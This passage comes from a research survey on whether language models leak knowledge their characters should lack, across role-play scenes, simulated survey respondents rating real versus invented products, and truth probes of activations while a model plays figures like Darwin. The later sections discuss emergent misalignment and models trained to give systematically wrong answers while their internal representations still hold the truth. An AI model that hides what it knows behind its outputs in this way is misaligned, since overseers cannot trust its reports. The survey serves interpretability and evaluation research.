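| Full record, with the boundary stated as a rule | 31 | 96 |
| Model filters the record itself before replying | 19 | 73 |
| Program removes the hidden event | 0 | 87 |
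| Character view | 0 | 87 |

Removing the event does as well as the character view in this table, but characters then often miss even the part of the event they could observe. In a separate comparison with four models, characters reported that part, such as Alex sending a message, in 32% of replies after removal and in 100% with the character view.

A model that does the filtering itself can also remove information the character should have. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a scene to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when its character understood Japanese, and its permitted use in such scenes fell from 86% to zero. The net use of 19 also combines uneven results. Filtering nearly stopped the leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but unheard speech still leaked at 48 points.

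A milder version asks the model to list what the character can perceive and understand, and then to answer from the list. This cut net use in the first study by 64.7% on average. TimeChara added a similar step, in which the model worked out where an event falls in the story before role-playing, and this greatly reduced leaks about the future. The list only helps if it leaves out what the character can't perceive or understand. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden words in 91% of its lists for speech that the character couldn't understand.

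Other designers also control what reaches the model, as Tang and colleagues do with ReverieMem. In the simulated groups of *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a program builds a separate observation for each agent at every turn, so that a private message reaches only its recipients. These methods all depend on correct records of who knows what.

Giving each character only the information it could have may make a simulation look worse. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared simulations in which one model wrote every speaker's lines with simulations in which each speaker had information that the others lacked. The models did better when one of them could see everything, although people in real conversations can't. A designer who switched to separate views might mistake the drop in performance for a fault in the simulation.

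### How far the result reaches

The scenes are short, come from templates and hide one fact each. The scorer recognizes only 12 objects and 12 places, with their synonyms. It agrees so well with human readers because the test is this narrow, but the results don't show how often characters would leak hidden facts in a long game with many people and many secrets. The scorer also can't detect hints, as when a character says nothing about the church but suggests bringing gloves.

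Net use is a rate, so it can't show that any single reply leaked. This is a serious problem in the search test, where a character that knows nothing still picks the right place about half the time, but a small one in speech, where very few replies named the right object or place by luck.

Swapping the fact works only because it is in the prompt. Changing a fact the model learned in training, such as which side won an election, would require training a second model. GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that it could forecast from January 2023 without using its knowledge of what happened next.

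*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) tests a character's knowledge without twins, so it is a useful comparison for seeing what twins add. It stops a story partway through and lets model-played characters continue it, mainly to study how much of a character's behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the model. Before using a character's choices, it checks the character's knowledge with one question about a fact from another character's private information. For example, a girl called Sela should not know what happens when someone puts wine and fruit into a certain mug. A language model then judges whether her answer shows that she knows this.

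The judge found leaks in 6 to 11 of the 71 to 76 characters that each of six models played, or 51 of 444 in total. Three human readers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, half of which it had called leaks, and a majority of the readers agreed with the judge on 88. The published figures don't show how many of the 12 disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed leaks. If all were false alarms, the true rate would be about 9% instead of 11%, and if all were missed leaks, it would be about 33%.

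ANIMASK's audit also has no baseline for guessing, and the question about the mug already mentions the wine and the fruit. The model may not always have the secret, either. The researchers chose stories that the models hadn't memorised, so the model may have no access to a fact from another character's card. Sometimes, though, the character's own instructions contain the secret. Sela's instructions list, under "You do not know", that the woman she is following drinks white wine with fruit every morning.

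## Survey respondents rating real and invented items

A survey rating has no correct answer to check it against. If a simulated respondent who knows little about supplements gives psyllium husk, a plant fibre, 4 out of 7, the rating could be a blind guess or could reflect what the model has read about the product. Zhang's counterfactual twins can't distinguish these cases, because the product's reputation is in the model's weights.

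Lee and colleagues at the company Dalpha compared each persona's rating of a real product with its rating of an invented one, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The model should have no stored facts about Psyllyer humb, so a persona that is equally ignorant of both should give them similar ratings on average. Asking the persona whether it knows the product would be circular, since the simulation under test also produces that answer.

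### Why matching human answers is not enough

Researchers usually check simulated respondents against real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is too little evidence of how a model produces its answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) compared two models' answers with more than 70,000 real ones from the World Values Survey. Adding a persona to the prompt brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers less accurate, but the comparison can't show whether this happened because the models used knowledge the persona could not have.

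A difference between simulated and real respondents that looks like leakage may have another cause. According to *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), simulated participants in three countries tended to be more financially literate than the real ones. They also tended to be more progressive, which the model's extra knowledge doesn't obviously explain.

A simulated respondent needs some of the model's knowledge, since even a person hearing of a new toothpaste for the first time knows what toothpaste is. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that simulated consumers could reproduce the main results of product surveys, but warns against relying on them for subjects that the training data barely cover. An invented twin therefore has to suggest the same kind of product while leaving out everything specific to the real one.

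### Making the twins

Lee and colleagues chose obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. They used reference works, regulators' pages and news reports to label each item's record as favourable or unfavourable, and left out items with a mixed record. Only one person did the labelling.

Some of the invented names came from a language model outside the families under test, and others came from a program that generates non-words. Lee and colleagues compared the real and invented names by their letter sequences, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and the probability a model assigns to them. They also looked for the exact names in Wikipedia, Wikidata and OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work.

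They then asked each model they planned to test whether it recognised the candidates, and discarded any candidate for which at least one model answered yes. This removed 697 of the 1,158 candidates. Fourteen of the 192 real items had no candidates left, so they dropped those items. That left 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable items, each with one twin.

Losing 60% of the candidates is unusual. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also used the tested model to screen invented entities, and only four of about 50 failed. Its rule was more lenient because it used one model and averaged over several prompts. Names that closely imitate real products may also be easier to mistake for them.

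### A technique for catching people who bluff

Psychologists have long used invented items to detect people who exaggerate what they know. In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with a list of items that did not exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues developed the idea into a questionnaire of 150 items, 30 of them invented, from fields such as history, physics and consumer products. People rate their familiarity with each from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

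Mixing real and invented items in a survey helps researchers distinguish knowledge from a habit of claiming it. In a group of 137 students, respondents claimed at least some familiarity with an average of 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. A well-read student claims more of the real items, while a bluffer claims more of both. Paulhus and colleagues scored accuracy and bias separately, and found that accuracy was associated with IQ and bias with narcissism. Warning people that some items didn't exist reduced over-claiming, although narcissists still over-claimed more than others.

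The questionnaire has been much less informative about language models. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) stopped using it because GPT got a perfect score twice. Lee and colleagues kept the invented items but used their ratings as a baseline for the ratings of real ones. A closer precedent is a 1992 study by Stanovich and Cunningham, who measured people's knowledge of authors by subtracting the rate at which they claimed to know invented authors from the rate for real ones.

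### Three ways to establish ignorance

The experiment used five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. For each kind of item, Lee and colleagues wrote three profiles of people with little relevant knowledge and one of an expert. They also ran a version without any persona.

A profile of a layperson doesn't rule out knowing a particular item. When asked, the low-knowledge personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items and 4.9% of the unfavourable ones. These claims may be reasonable, since plenty of people without scientific training have heard of psyllium husk. Lee and colleagues therefore used three ways to establish that the persona didn't know the item:

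- They asked whether it knew the item before asking for a rating, and kept only the trials where it said no.
- They asked the same question after the rating, and again kept only the trials where it said no.
- They added a sentence to the prompt stating that the person had never heard of the item.

The sentence is the main test, because it doesn't depend on the persona's account of itself.

The expert persona served as a control in which the model was permitted to use its knowledge. The persona's average rating ranged across models from 5.3 to 5.7 for favourable items and from 2.0 to 2.5 for unfavourable ones. The models therefore appear to know a good deal about the items, and the rating scale can capture that knowledge.

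In all, the models gave 145,560 ratings, 32,760 of them with the sentence in the prompt. The precision of the results depends more on the number of items than on the number of ratings, because repeated ratings of one item tend to agree. Lee and colleagues therefore resampled whole pairs of items when they calculated the margins of error.

### What the personas said and how they rated

A separate test used 24 real items. Each prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item, and the model had to say whether the persona knew it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 96 times and never said that the persona knew the item.

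This is a weak test of ignorance, because the model only has to repeat what is in the prompt. The ratings gave a different result. Similarly, the forecasters whose written reasoning was clean still made forecasts that were too accurate. The table shows the average rating of real items minus that of their twins, on the seven-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Basis for treating the persona as ignorant | Favourable items | Unfavourable items |
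|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | 0.324 (0.243 to 0.407) | 0.077 (−0.057 to 0.204) |
| Said no before rating | 0.391 (0.305 to 0.479) | 0.093 (−0.066 to 0.249) |
| Said no after rating | 0.467 (0.361 to 0.576) | 0.096 (−0.062 to 0.246) |

Even when the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of them, favourable real items scored about a third of a point higher than their twins. The gap appeared for all three sets of low-knowledge profiles and in every model, ranging from 0.188 in GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 88 favourable items, 72 had higher ratings than their twins, and the gap was still 0.229 without the ten items that contributed most, so it doesn't come from just a handful of famous products.

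The effect is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between the expert's ratings of favourable and unfavourable items, and nobody could detect it in a single answer. But it would matter in a survey that compared an obscure existing product with a new concept, since the existing product could gain about 0.3 points just by being real.

### Familiarity and content

A model might rate a real item higher because the name is familiar, or because it knows something good about the item. Lee and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing items with good and bad records. Let F be the effect of familiarity and S the effect of content. If familiarity raises both kinds of item equally, and good and bad facts have equal and opposite effects, then

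favourable gap = F + S

unfavourable gap = F − S

which gives

F = (favourable gap + unfavourable gap) / 2

S = (favourable gap − unfavourable gap) / 2

For household chemicals, the gaps were +0.285 and −0.565, so

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425

On this reading, the personas mostly responded to what the model knew about the chemicals. The gap between the ratings of the good and bad chemicals was larger than the gap between their twins by 0.85 points, or twice S.

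The value of F is harder to believe, because it implies that familiarity makes a chemical seem slightly less safe. Bad facts may count for more than good ones. If familiarity added 0.10 points, a good record added 0.185 and a bad record took away 0.665, the result would be the same two gaps, so the data can't distinguish this explanation from the published split. The observed gaps don't depend on the assumptions.

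### How an average near zero hid two effects

The results for each kind of item, with the sentence in the prompt, give much more reason to suspect that knowledge of bad records leaks than the combined result for unfavourable items does. The combined gap was only 0.077, and its interval included zero.

| Kind of item | Favourable gap | Unfavourable gap | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | 0.425 |
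| Food additives | 0.505 | −0.153 | 0.176 | 0.329 |
| Skincare | 0.315 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.077 |
| Supplements | 0.328 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.072 |
| Brands | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.148 | −0.096 |

The question about household chemicals was how safe they are to use around the home, which directly concerns the documented hazard. The question about brands was how likely the person would be to buy from the company, which only indirectly concerns its record. Lee and colleagues classed the questions about chemicals and food additives as direct, and those about brands and civic organisations as indirect. The average unfavourable gap was −0.359 for the direct questions (−0.613 to −0.125) and +0.438 for the indirect ones (0.285 to 0.599).

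They chose this grouping after seeing that the overall average was near zero, so its result is a hypothesis that needs testing in another experiment. The direct result also depends heavily on household chemicals, because the interval for food additives alone included zero (−0.463 to 0.136). The signs were the same with the other two ways of establishing ignorance, but those tests used the same items and models, so they do not independently confirm the result.

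The subject changes along with the question, so the wording may not be the cause. A better experiment would ask both questions about the same item, for example how safe a cleaning product is and how likely the person is to buy it. Whatever the cause, the grouping shows that averaging over different questions can cancel large errors.

### How much the names give away

The comparison works only if a real name and its invented twin would look alike to someone who knew neither. The pair that Lee and colleagues use as their illustration clearly fails this condition, because a person who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows that a husk is part of a plant, whereas "humb" means nothing. That person could reasonably prefer the real product, and a persona that did the same wouldn't be leaking.

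A product's name can affect how people rate it even when they know nothing about the product. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked students to rate the harmfulness of made-up food additives from 1 to 7. The students rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names, such as Hnegripitrom, as more harmful than those with easier names, such as Magnalroxate. The difference was 0.42 points in one group of 20 students and 1.08 in another of 15, both larger than the main gap of 0.324.

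The size of that effect is doubtful. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* later found that it depended strongly on the particular names. With newly made names, the effect appeared only when pronounceability was confounded with word length. Averaging over 88 pairs partly protects Lee and colleagues' result from this problem, because one oddly chosen twin matters less, but it doesn't help if the invented names are systematically more awkward than the real ones.

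Real and invented names show some sign of a systematic difference in token count. Lee and colleagues measured how well the count distinguishes the two, on a scale where 0.5 means it is useless and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They aimed for a score below 0.60 but got 0.602 with an approximation of OpenAI's tokens and 0.646 with Gemini's. The first miss is trivial, but the second is more serious because a Gemini model could detect the difference in form. These figures cover the whole collection of names, so the match could be better or worse among the 178 pairs in the analysis. If the models did use this cue, some of the gap would be a reaction to odd-looking text.

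The twins also kept some of the real items' good or bad associations. Without a persona, the models rated twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones. People react to invented words in a similar way. Gatti, Raveling and colleagues (2024) found in *Valence without meaning* that the best predictors of how pleasant people thought an invented word was were its letters and the real words it resembled.

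The problem this objection raises could widen the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. If the real name and its twin carry the same association, subtracting one rating from the other removes it. If the association is stronger in the real name, the gap is too large. If the model reads "Psyllyer humb" as a misspelling and rates psyllium husk both times, the gap is too small. The 0.791 shows that the models can partly tell good items from bad ones by name alone, so S can't be a pure measure of stored facts.

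### Screening with the models under test

Using the tested models to screen the twins creates a different bias. The models claimed to recognise 0.0% of the twins in the main experiment, but that rate was bound to be low because Lee and colleagues had already discarded every name that any of the models recognised. The remaining names may be those that look least like real products, which could widen the gap.

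Lee and colleagues checked for this by sorting the twins into four groups by plausibility. The gap for favourable items was between 0.290 and 0.699 in every group, and they report that it wasn't concentrated among the least plausible twins. This evidence is useful, but it probably doesn't come from the main test, where the gap was 0.324. If the groups were equal in size, their average gap would be at least 0.392.

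Screening can also miss names that a model will later treat as real, because a question that assumes an item exists encourages the model to assume so too. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names. On one subset of invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro neither expressed doubt nor declined to answer 2.8% of the time when asked whether the term existed, but 35.0% of the time when asked what it meant.

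Rating questions also presuppose that the item exists, so a twin that passed the recognition check could still have seemed genuine when the persona rated it, which would make the gap smaller. Both biases are plausible, and the experiment doesn't show which is stronger. Screening the twins with models not otherwise used in the study would avoid relying on the tested models' own answers, but it wouldn't stop a model from treating an invented name as real.

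### The missing uninformed people

Lee and colleagues had no ratings from real people who didn't know the items, which is the study's most serious limitation. Without those ratings, nobody can say how much of the 0.324 difference is leakage. If uninformed people also rated the real items about 0.3 points above their invented twins, the personas would be behaving as they should. If people rated both the same, the whole difference would be an error in the simulation. People could even show a larger difference than the models do.

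Researchers could easily run the experiment by showing people the same pairs, asking which names they recognise, and keeping only the ratings of items that were new to them. They could also use several twins for each item to measure how much the results depend on any one invented name.

The well-supported finding so far is that telling a persona it has never heard of an item doesn't make the model rate that item like an invented one. The model's stored knowledge probably explains part of this, especially for household chemicals, where a general preference for real-sounding names would have raised the ratings of hazardous products instead of lowering them. Even this result isn't conclusive, because the products' names could have lowered the ratings just by sounding hazardous. The five models come from only two companies, and the size of the gap may differ in other companies' models.

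### Using twins in a working survey

Lee and colleagues suggest adding screened twins to simulated surveys and measuring the gap for each type of question, which requires no access to the model's internals. The gap can show that a model is treating real items differently, but researchers shouldn't correct for it by subtracting 0.324 from every rating, because some of that difference may belong in an uninformed person's answer.

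The twins would not detect a model that had memorised the questionnaire itself. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models for this with Lithuanian translations of three workplace questionnaires. The worst model reproduced 4.7% of the items more or less word for word, and 22 models reproduced none. Memorised wording therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the models' performance on those questionnaires, but the result could differ for widely published English ones.

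The method is also limited to questions about things with obscure names. A researcher can invent a supplement that resembles psyllium husk, but can't invent an equivalent for inflation or immigration, which are common subjects in opinion surveys.

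## Probing internal activations while a model plays a historical figure

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA, but the denial doesn't reveal what has happened to the model's knowledge of genetics. With an open model, a researcher can also examine the *activations*, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text, and check whether they still differ between statements that are true by today's knowledge and statements that are false.

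In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) probed models' internal activations while the models played 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They used Llama 3.3 70B for most of the work and repeated the main experiments on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B.

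### How a linear probe for truth works

A linear probe reads one property from a model's activations. To train one for truth, Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset. They recorded the activations in one layer at the last token of each statement. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

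p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights to bring p close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, with a penalty for large weights.

To test a persona, the researchers put a new statement in the user's message, after the text that sets up the persona, and calculated s. The probe is therefore applied to something Darwin is told rather than something he claims. Placing the statements in the model's own reply gave similar results.

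A change of format can raise or lower every score at once, so the scores need a common scale:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the average raw score of statements known to be false, and T is the average for those known to be true. After rescaling, a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. In an invented example where F is −4 and T is 6, a statement whose raw score rises from −3 to −2.5 moves from 0.10 to 0.15 on the rescaled measure.

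### Beliefs that turned out to be false

The main test uses *era-believed* statements, which the persona would have accepted but which are now known to be false, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. It compares these with *era-false* statements on similar topics, which are also false but which the persona would have rejected. The test needs statements like these because a statement that both Darwin and the model accept, such as one about natural selection, can't distinguish his beliefs from the model's.

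The probe is tested on statements now known to be false, some of which Darwin believed, such as that the aether exists, and some of which he rejected. If role-play changes only what the model says, the probe should classify both kinds as false. If the model adopts Darwin's view of the world, the probe should score the statements he believed closer to true, and its scores for the ones he rejected should not change. Each persona had 120 statements of each kind. Claude models wrote and checked them, so the division between what Darwin believed and what he rejected depends on a language model's knowledge of history.

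Sturgeon and colleagues first set up the personas in three fairly light ways: a detailed prompt, 32 biographical questions and answers placed before the test, and fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. With the prompt or the fine-tuning, Llama answered questions about its name and birthplace in character at least 98% of the time. With the biographical examples, it did so only 50% of the time, so finding little change inside the model is less informative for that method.

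For each method, they calculated

gap = change in era-believed score − change in era-false score

In raw scores, the gap on Llama was 0.86 with the prompt, 0.46 with the examples and 0.93 with fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas. In one layer, the prompt lowered the era-believed scores by 0.91 and the era-false scores by 1.88, so a positive gap doesn't mean that claims about the aether began to score as true.

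On the common scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), fine-tuning raised the scores of statements believed at the time but false today by 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. After fine-tuning, these statements averaged 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for statements that were both accepted at the time and true today. They must already have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, perhaps because they sound plausible. For prompting, the gap in Qwen was 0.033. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the model's representation of truth largely unchanged.

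In an earlier layer of Llama, the biographical examples had part of their effect even when they described people other than the persona. The gap was 0.88 with facts from the persona's own life, 0.67 with facts from other people's lives and about 0.35 with encyclopedia facts. In Qwen, only the persona's own facts produced a positive gap.

### The evidence about DNA is thinner

DNA belongs to a different group of statements, the modern truths that the persona could not have known. This group matters more for leakage than the aether does. Raw scores for these statements fell by 1.73 with the prompt, about as much as scores for truths already accepted in the persona's time (1.61). That would suggest playing Darwin doesn't make the model treat DNA as less true than natural selection.

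But these figures come from layer 30 of Llama, and in another check the probe could not tell true statements from false ones in layers 24 to 30 once they were in chat format. It worked well in layer 56, which the researchers used for the main results. The breakdown also leaves out false statements about the modern world, so it can't show whether the probe still separates true statements about DNA from false ones.

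### Giving up a belief when challenged

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the personas stood by their beliefs. They began each conversation with the persona asserting a statement people believed in its era, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the persona defended its claim and whether it reasoned from it.

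The fine-tuned Llama personas defended statements believed in their era 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. They often withdrew the claim while staying in character, so a breakdown in role-play doesn't fully explain the low rates. Probe scores were weakly related to whether the personas defended a statement. They defended about 7% of statements with low scores and 27% of those with high scores.

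The same personas defended 64.9% of statements that were accepted at the time and are still true. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence of leakage. Darwin would have believed both kinds of statement and could not have known which would later be disproved. A persona that gives up the aether but keeps natural selection is behaving as if it knew, much as the survey respondents rated products they denied knowing.

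The contrast may also arise because beliefs that later proved false were less secure even in 1882. The study didn't match the two kinds of statement for how firmly people held them. Darwin's prompt also calls him modest and willing to admit uncertainty, but that should make him retreat from true claims as well.

### Training that begins to change the representation

A more intensive method, Open Character Training, did begin to shift the scores. For each persona, the researchers wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model wrote replies that followed the description, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer these to its own out-of-character replies. They then trained Llama on self-descriptions written in character.

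The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning and with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material (here, bad medical advice) makes it behave badly in general. All figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift of false statements towards true (0 to 1) | Defended when challenged (%) | Used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
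| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The size of the shift for Open Character Training is unclear. The paper describes the 0.12 as a shift in one place and elsewhere as the layer 30 gap between era-believed and era-false statements. In layer 56, that gap is 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original probe on a new scale. All of these values are positive, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

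These personas also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The retrained probe's scores for truths that the persona's era rejected fell relative to its scores for truths the era accepted. Ordinary fine-tuning did not clearly produce this drop, and the original probe's scores did not confirm the drop.

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, such as Holocaust denial, while the other two figures cover a mixture of 13 kinds of statement. The misaligned models also often defended simple errors, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. They may therefore have stood by false claims more because of a general tendency not to back down than because of a new set of beliefs.

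### Whether the character is dead

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of probe and found that role-play had a larger effect. They tested whether a model playing a dead person still represents that the person is dead, which it would need to work out where the person's knowledge ends.

They trained one probe on activations after the prompt "You are [name]" and another after "Tell me something about [name]". The names came from a list of 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people. They held back a fifth of the names for testing. They also asked the model directly. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

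| Test | Outside role-play | In role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for dead or alive (% correct) | nearly 100 | about 85 |
| Model asked whether the person is dead or alive (% correct) | 100 | 88.9 |
| Model asked for the year of death (% correct) | about 91 | 84 |
| Probe for the dates of US presidents' terms (typical error in years) | 2.6 | 10.8 |

These results don't contradict the Darwin study, because the probes measure different things. A truth probe is applied to general statements, such as one about the aether, while this one detects a fact about the character the model is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one probe on plain statements and applied it to every prompted persona, whereas Bai and colleagues trained a new probe for each setting. The studies also used models of different sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

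The two prompts in the death experiment also differ in ways besides role-play. "Tell me something about Marie Curie" calls for a biography, in which her death is relevant, whereas "You are Marie Curie" doesn't call for one and implies a speaker who is in a sense alive. An accuracy of 85% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the information remained.

Both findings could make leakage more likely, because the first suggests that the model can still access knowledge the persona couldn't have, and the second suggests that role-play weakens the information it needs to tell where the persona's knowledge should end. Bai and colleagues had Llama play people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked it about presidents who served after their deaths. It declined or said it didn't know only 18.7% of the time, and often answered anyway. One model playing Marie Curie said it didn't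 know who the 46th president was, then had her ask her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden.

Llama declined to answer 75.5 percentage points more often when the prompt gave the historical figure's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event. In TimeChara, identifying when the event occurs in the story before starting the role-play had a similar effect.

Bai and colleagues' figures only weakly support their further claim that shifts in how the model represents time explain why it makes more mistakes in role-play. Llama's accuracy at judging whether a work of art came out in a certain year fell from 85.0% to 38.6% in role-play, but the probe's typical error for release dates rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. Such a small increase can't easily account for a loss of 46 points. Some of the "mistakes" may be good role-play, since a character who died in 1930 could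 reasonably answer "no" to a question about a song from 1975.

### Alice, Bob and the first quirky models

The idea of checking a model's activations when its answers are unreliable is older than either study. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high.

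They made 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's reply would repeat Bob's mistakes, while one that had learned to identify the correct answer would still give it.

The measure was the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They reported how much of the possible improvement the probe achieved:

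share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to match Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between the two. When probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's answers to hard ones, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference.

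This result is less surprising for some of the questions, because a model may have to work out the right sum before it can accept one whose first digit is one too high. Language inference is a better test because Bob's answer doesn't depend on the right one. He decides whether two sentences conflict by looking for words such as "not" and "never", yet the best probe still recovered 98% of the difference.

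The choice of layer mattered a lot. The outputs of probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, but those of some probes in later layers matched Bob's answers instead. A researcher who probed only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the right answer. Bob's mistakes also came from training on a fixed rule, so they are at best a rough guide to a model prompted to act ignorant.

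### Scores that reverse during a conversation

In later work at Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues found that role-play can change a truth probe's output (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and measured the gap between the probe's scores for the right and wrong answers.

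Lampinen and colleagues started with a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with reversed answers. A probe trained only on ordinary questions then scored wrong answers to basic science questions as more factual than right ones. It may therefore have learned which answer fits the situation instead of which is true. To correct for this, the researchers included opposite-day prompts in the training data and trained a probe that gave the right reading in both settings.

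Even the corrected probe's scores reversed in longer role-plays. In one conversation, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the scores for questions about chakras had reversed, while those for general science questions had hardly changed. The same happened when the researchers replayed a script that another model had written. A science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect.

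This makes the Darwin result less general. Sturgeon and colleagues set up the persona and then presented single statements, so a long conversation in which Darwin explains the aether might move the scores further. The stable scores for general science suggest that his knowledge of unrelated facts would remain intact. But some of the questions that reversed were about the model itself, such as whether it has conscious experiences. A role can change the right answer to those questions by changing who they are about, but it can't change the right answer for a statement about light.

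When a probe reads "false" partway through a conversation, the result is hard to interpret unless researchers have also tested the same probe at that point on questions whose answers can't have changed.

### What the probe might be reading instead

Three controls help to show whether a probe has found truth or something that often goes with it.

A probe with thousands of weights can probably fit 1,600 training statements even if the "true" and "false" labels are random. Training a probe on random labels shows how much of the fit comes from memorising, and that probe should do no better than guessing on new statements. Mallen and colleagues ran a related check using probes with random weights, choosing only which end of the scale counted as true. Some of these probes separated true from false reasonably well, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that training has found anything special.

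**New topics and formats.** A probe trained on statements about cities may have learned which cities are famous. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on all but one of their groups of statements and tested them on the remaining group. In Llama, the average AUC was 0.85 in layer 30 but 0.70 in layer 32, so performance can differ even between nearby layers. When they moved statements from plain text to chat format, the AUC in layer 56 was 0.92. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) hypothesizes that probes aimed at the persona a model has adopted will transfer better than ordinary ones.

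If the truth probe were detecting what Darwin would agree with, a higher score for the aether would show only that the model plays Darwin well. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate statements people believed in the persona's era from statements they considered false. It was right 95.2% of the time, so the model does represent what the persona would endorse. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was −0.003, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles, so the two probes detect almost unrelated features.

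For Open Character Training, Sturgeon and colleagues also removed the endorsement feature from the activations. This left 61% of the gap in Llama and 78% in Qwen, which is good evidence that the gap isn't just a measure of agreement with the persona. Other features could still contribute to it, and they acknowledge that the probe may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is.

### Knowledge that is present and knowledge that is used

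Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present in the model's activations. Leakage requires that information to affect the output, and even a model that portrays Darwin's ignorance well needs some knowledge he lacked. Probes are better suited to the earlier step of showing that the model has the knowledge the persona should lack.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a model's activations but doesn't determine its answer. Probes of the activations could identify which of two things causes the other with at least 94% accuracy, yet the models still gave wrong yes-or-no answers on some items that went against common sense.

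To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the answer changes. One way is *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Another is *activation patching*, which replaces some of the activations with those from a different run of the model. Zhang's twin scenes follow the same logic but change a sentence in the prompt. Patching could in principle test whether the model uses a fact stored in its weights.

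Mallen and colleagues tried a related intervention while Bob was in the prompt. They changed the activations h to

h′ = h − 2[(h − m) · w]w

where m is the average activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1. This moves the activation to the opposite side of the average, so a statement that looked true to the probe should look equally false. They then checked how well the model's answers still matched Bob's.

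The directions that changed the answers most came from a simple probe, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Directions from logistic regression, the method used in the Darwin study, changed the answers much less. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes had been most reliable. A direction that reliably distinguishes true from false statements may therefore have little influence on the answer.

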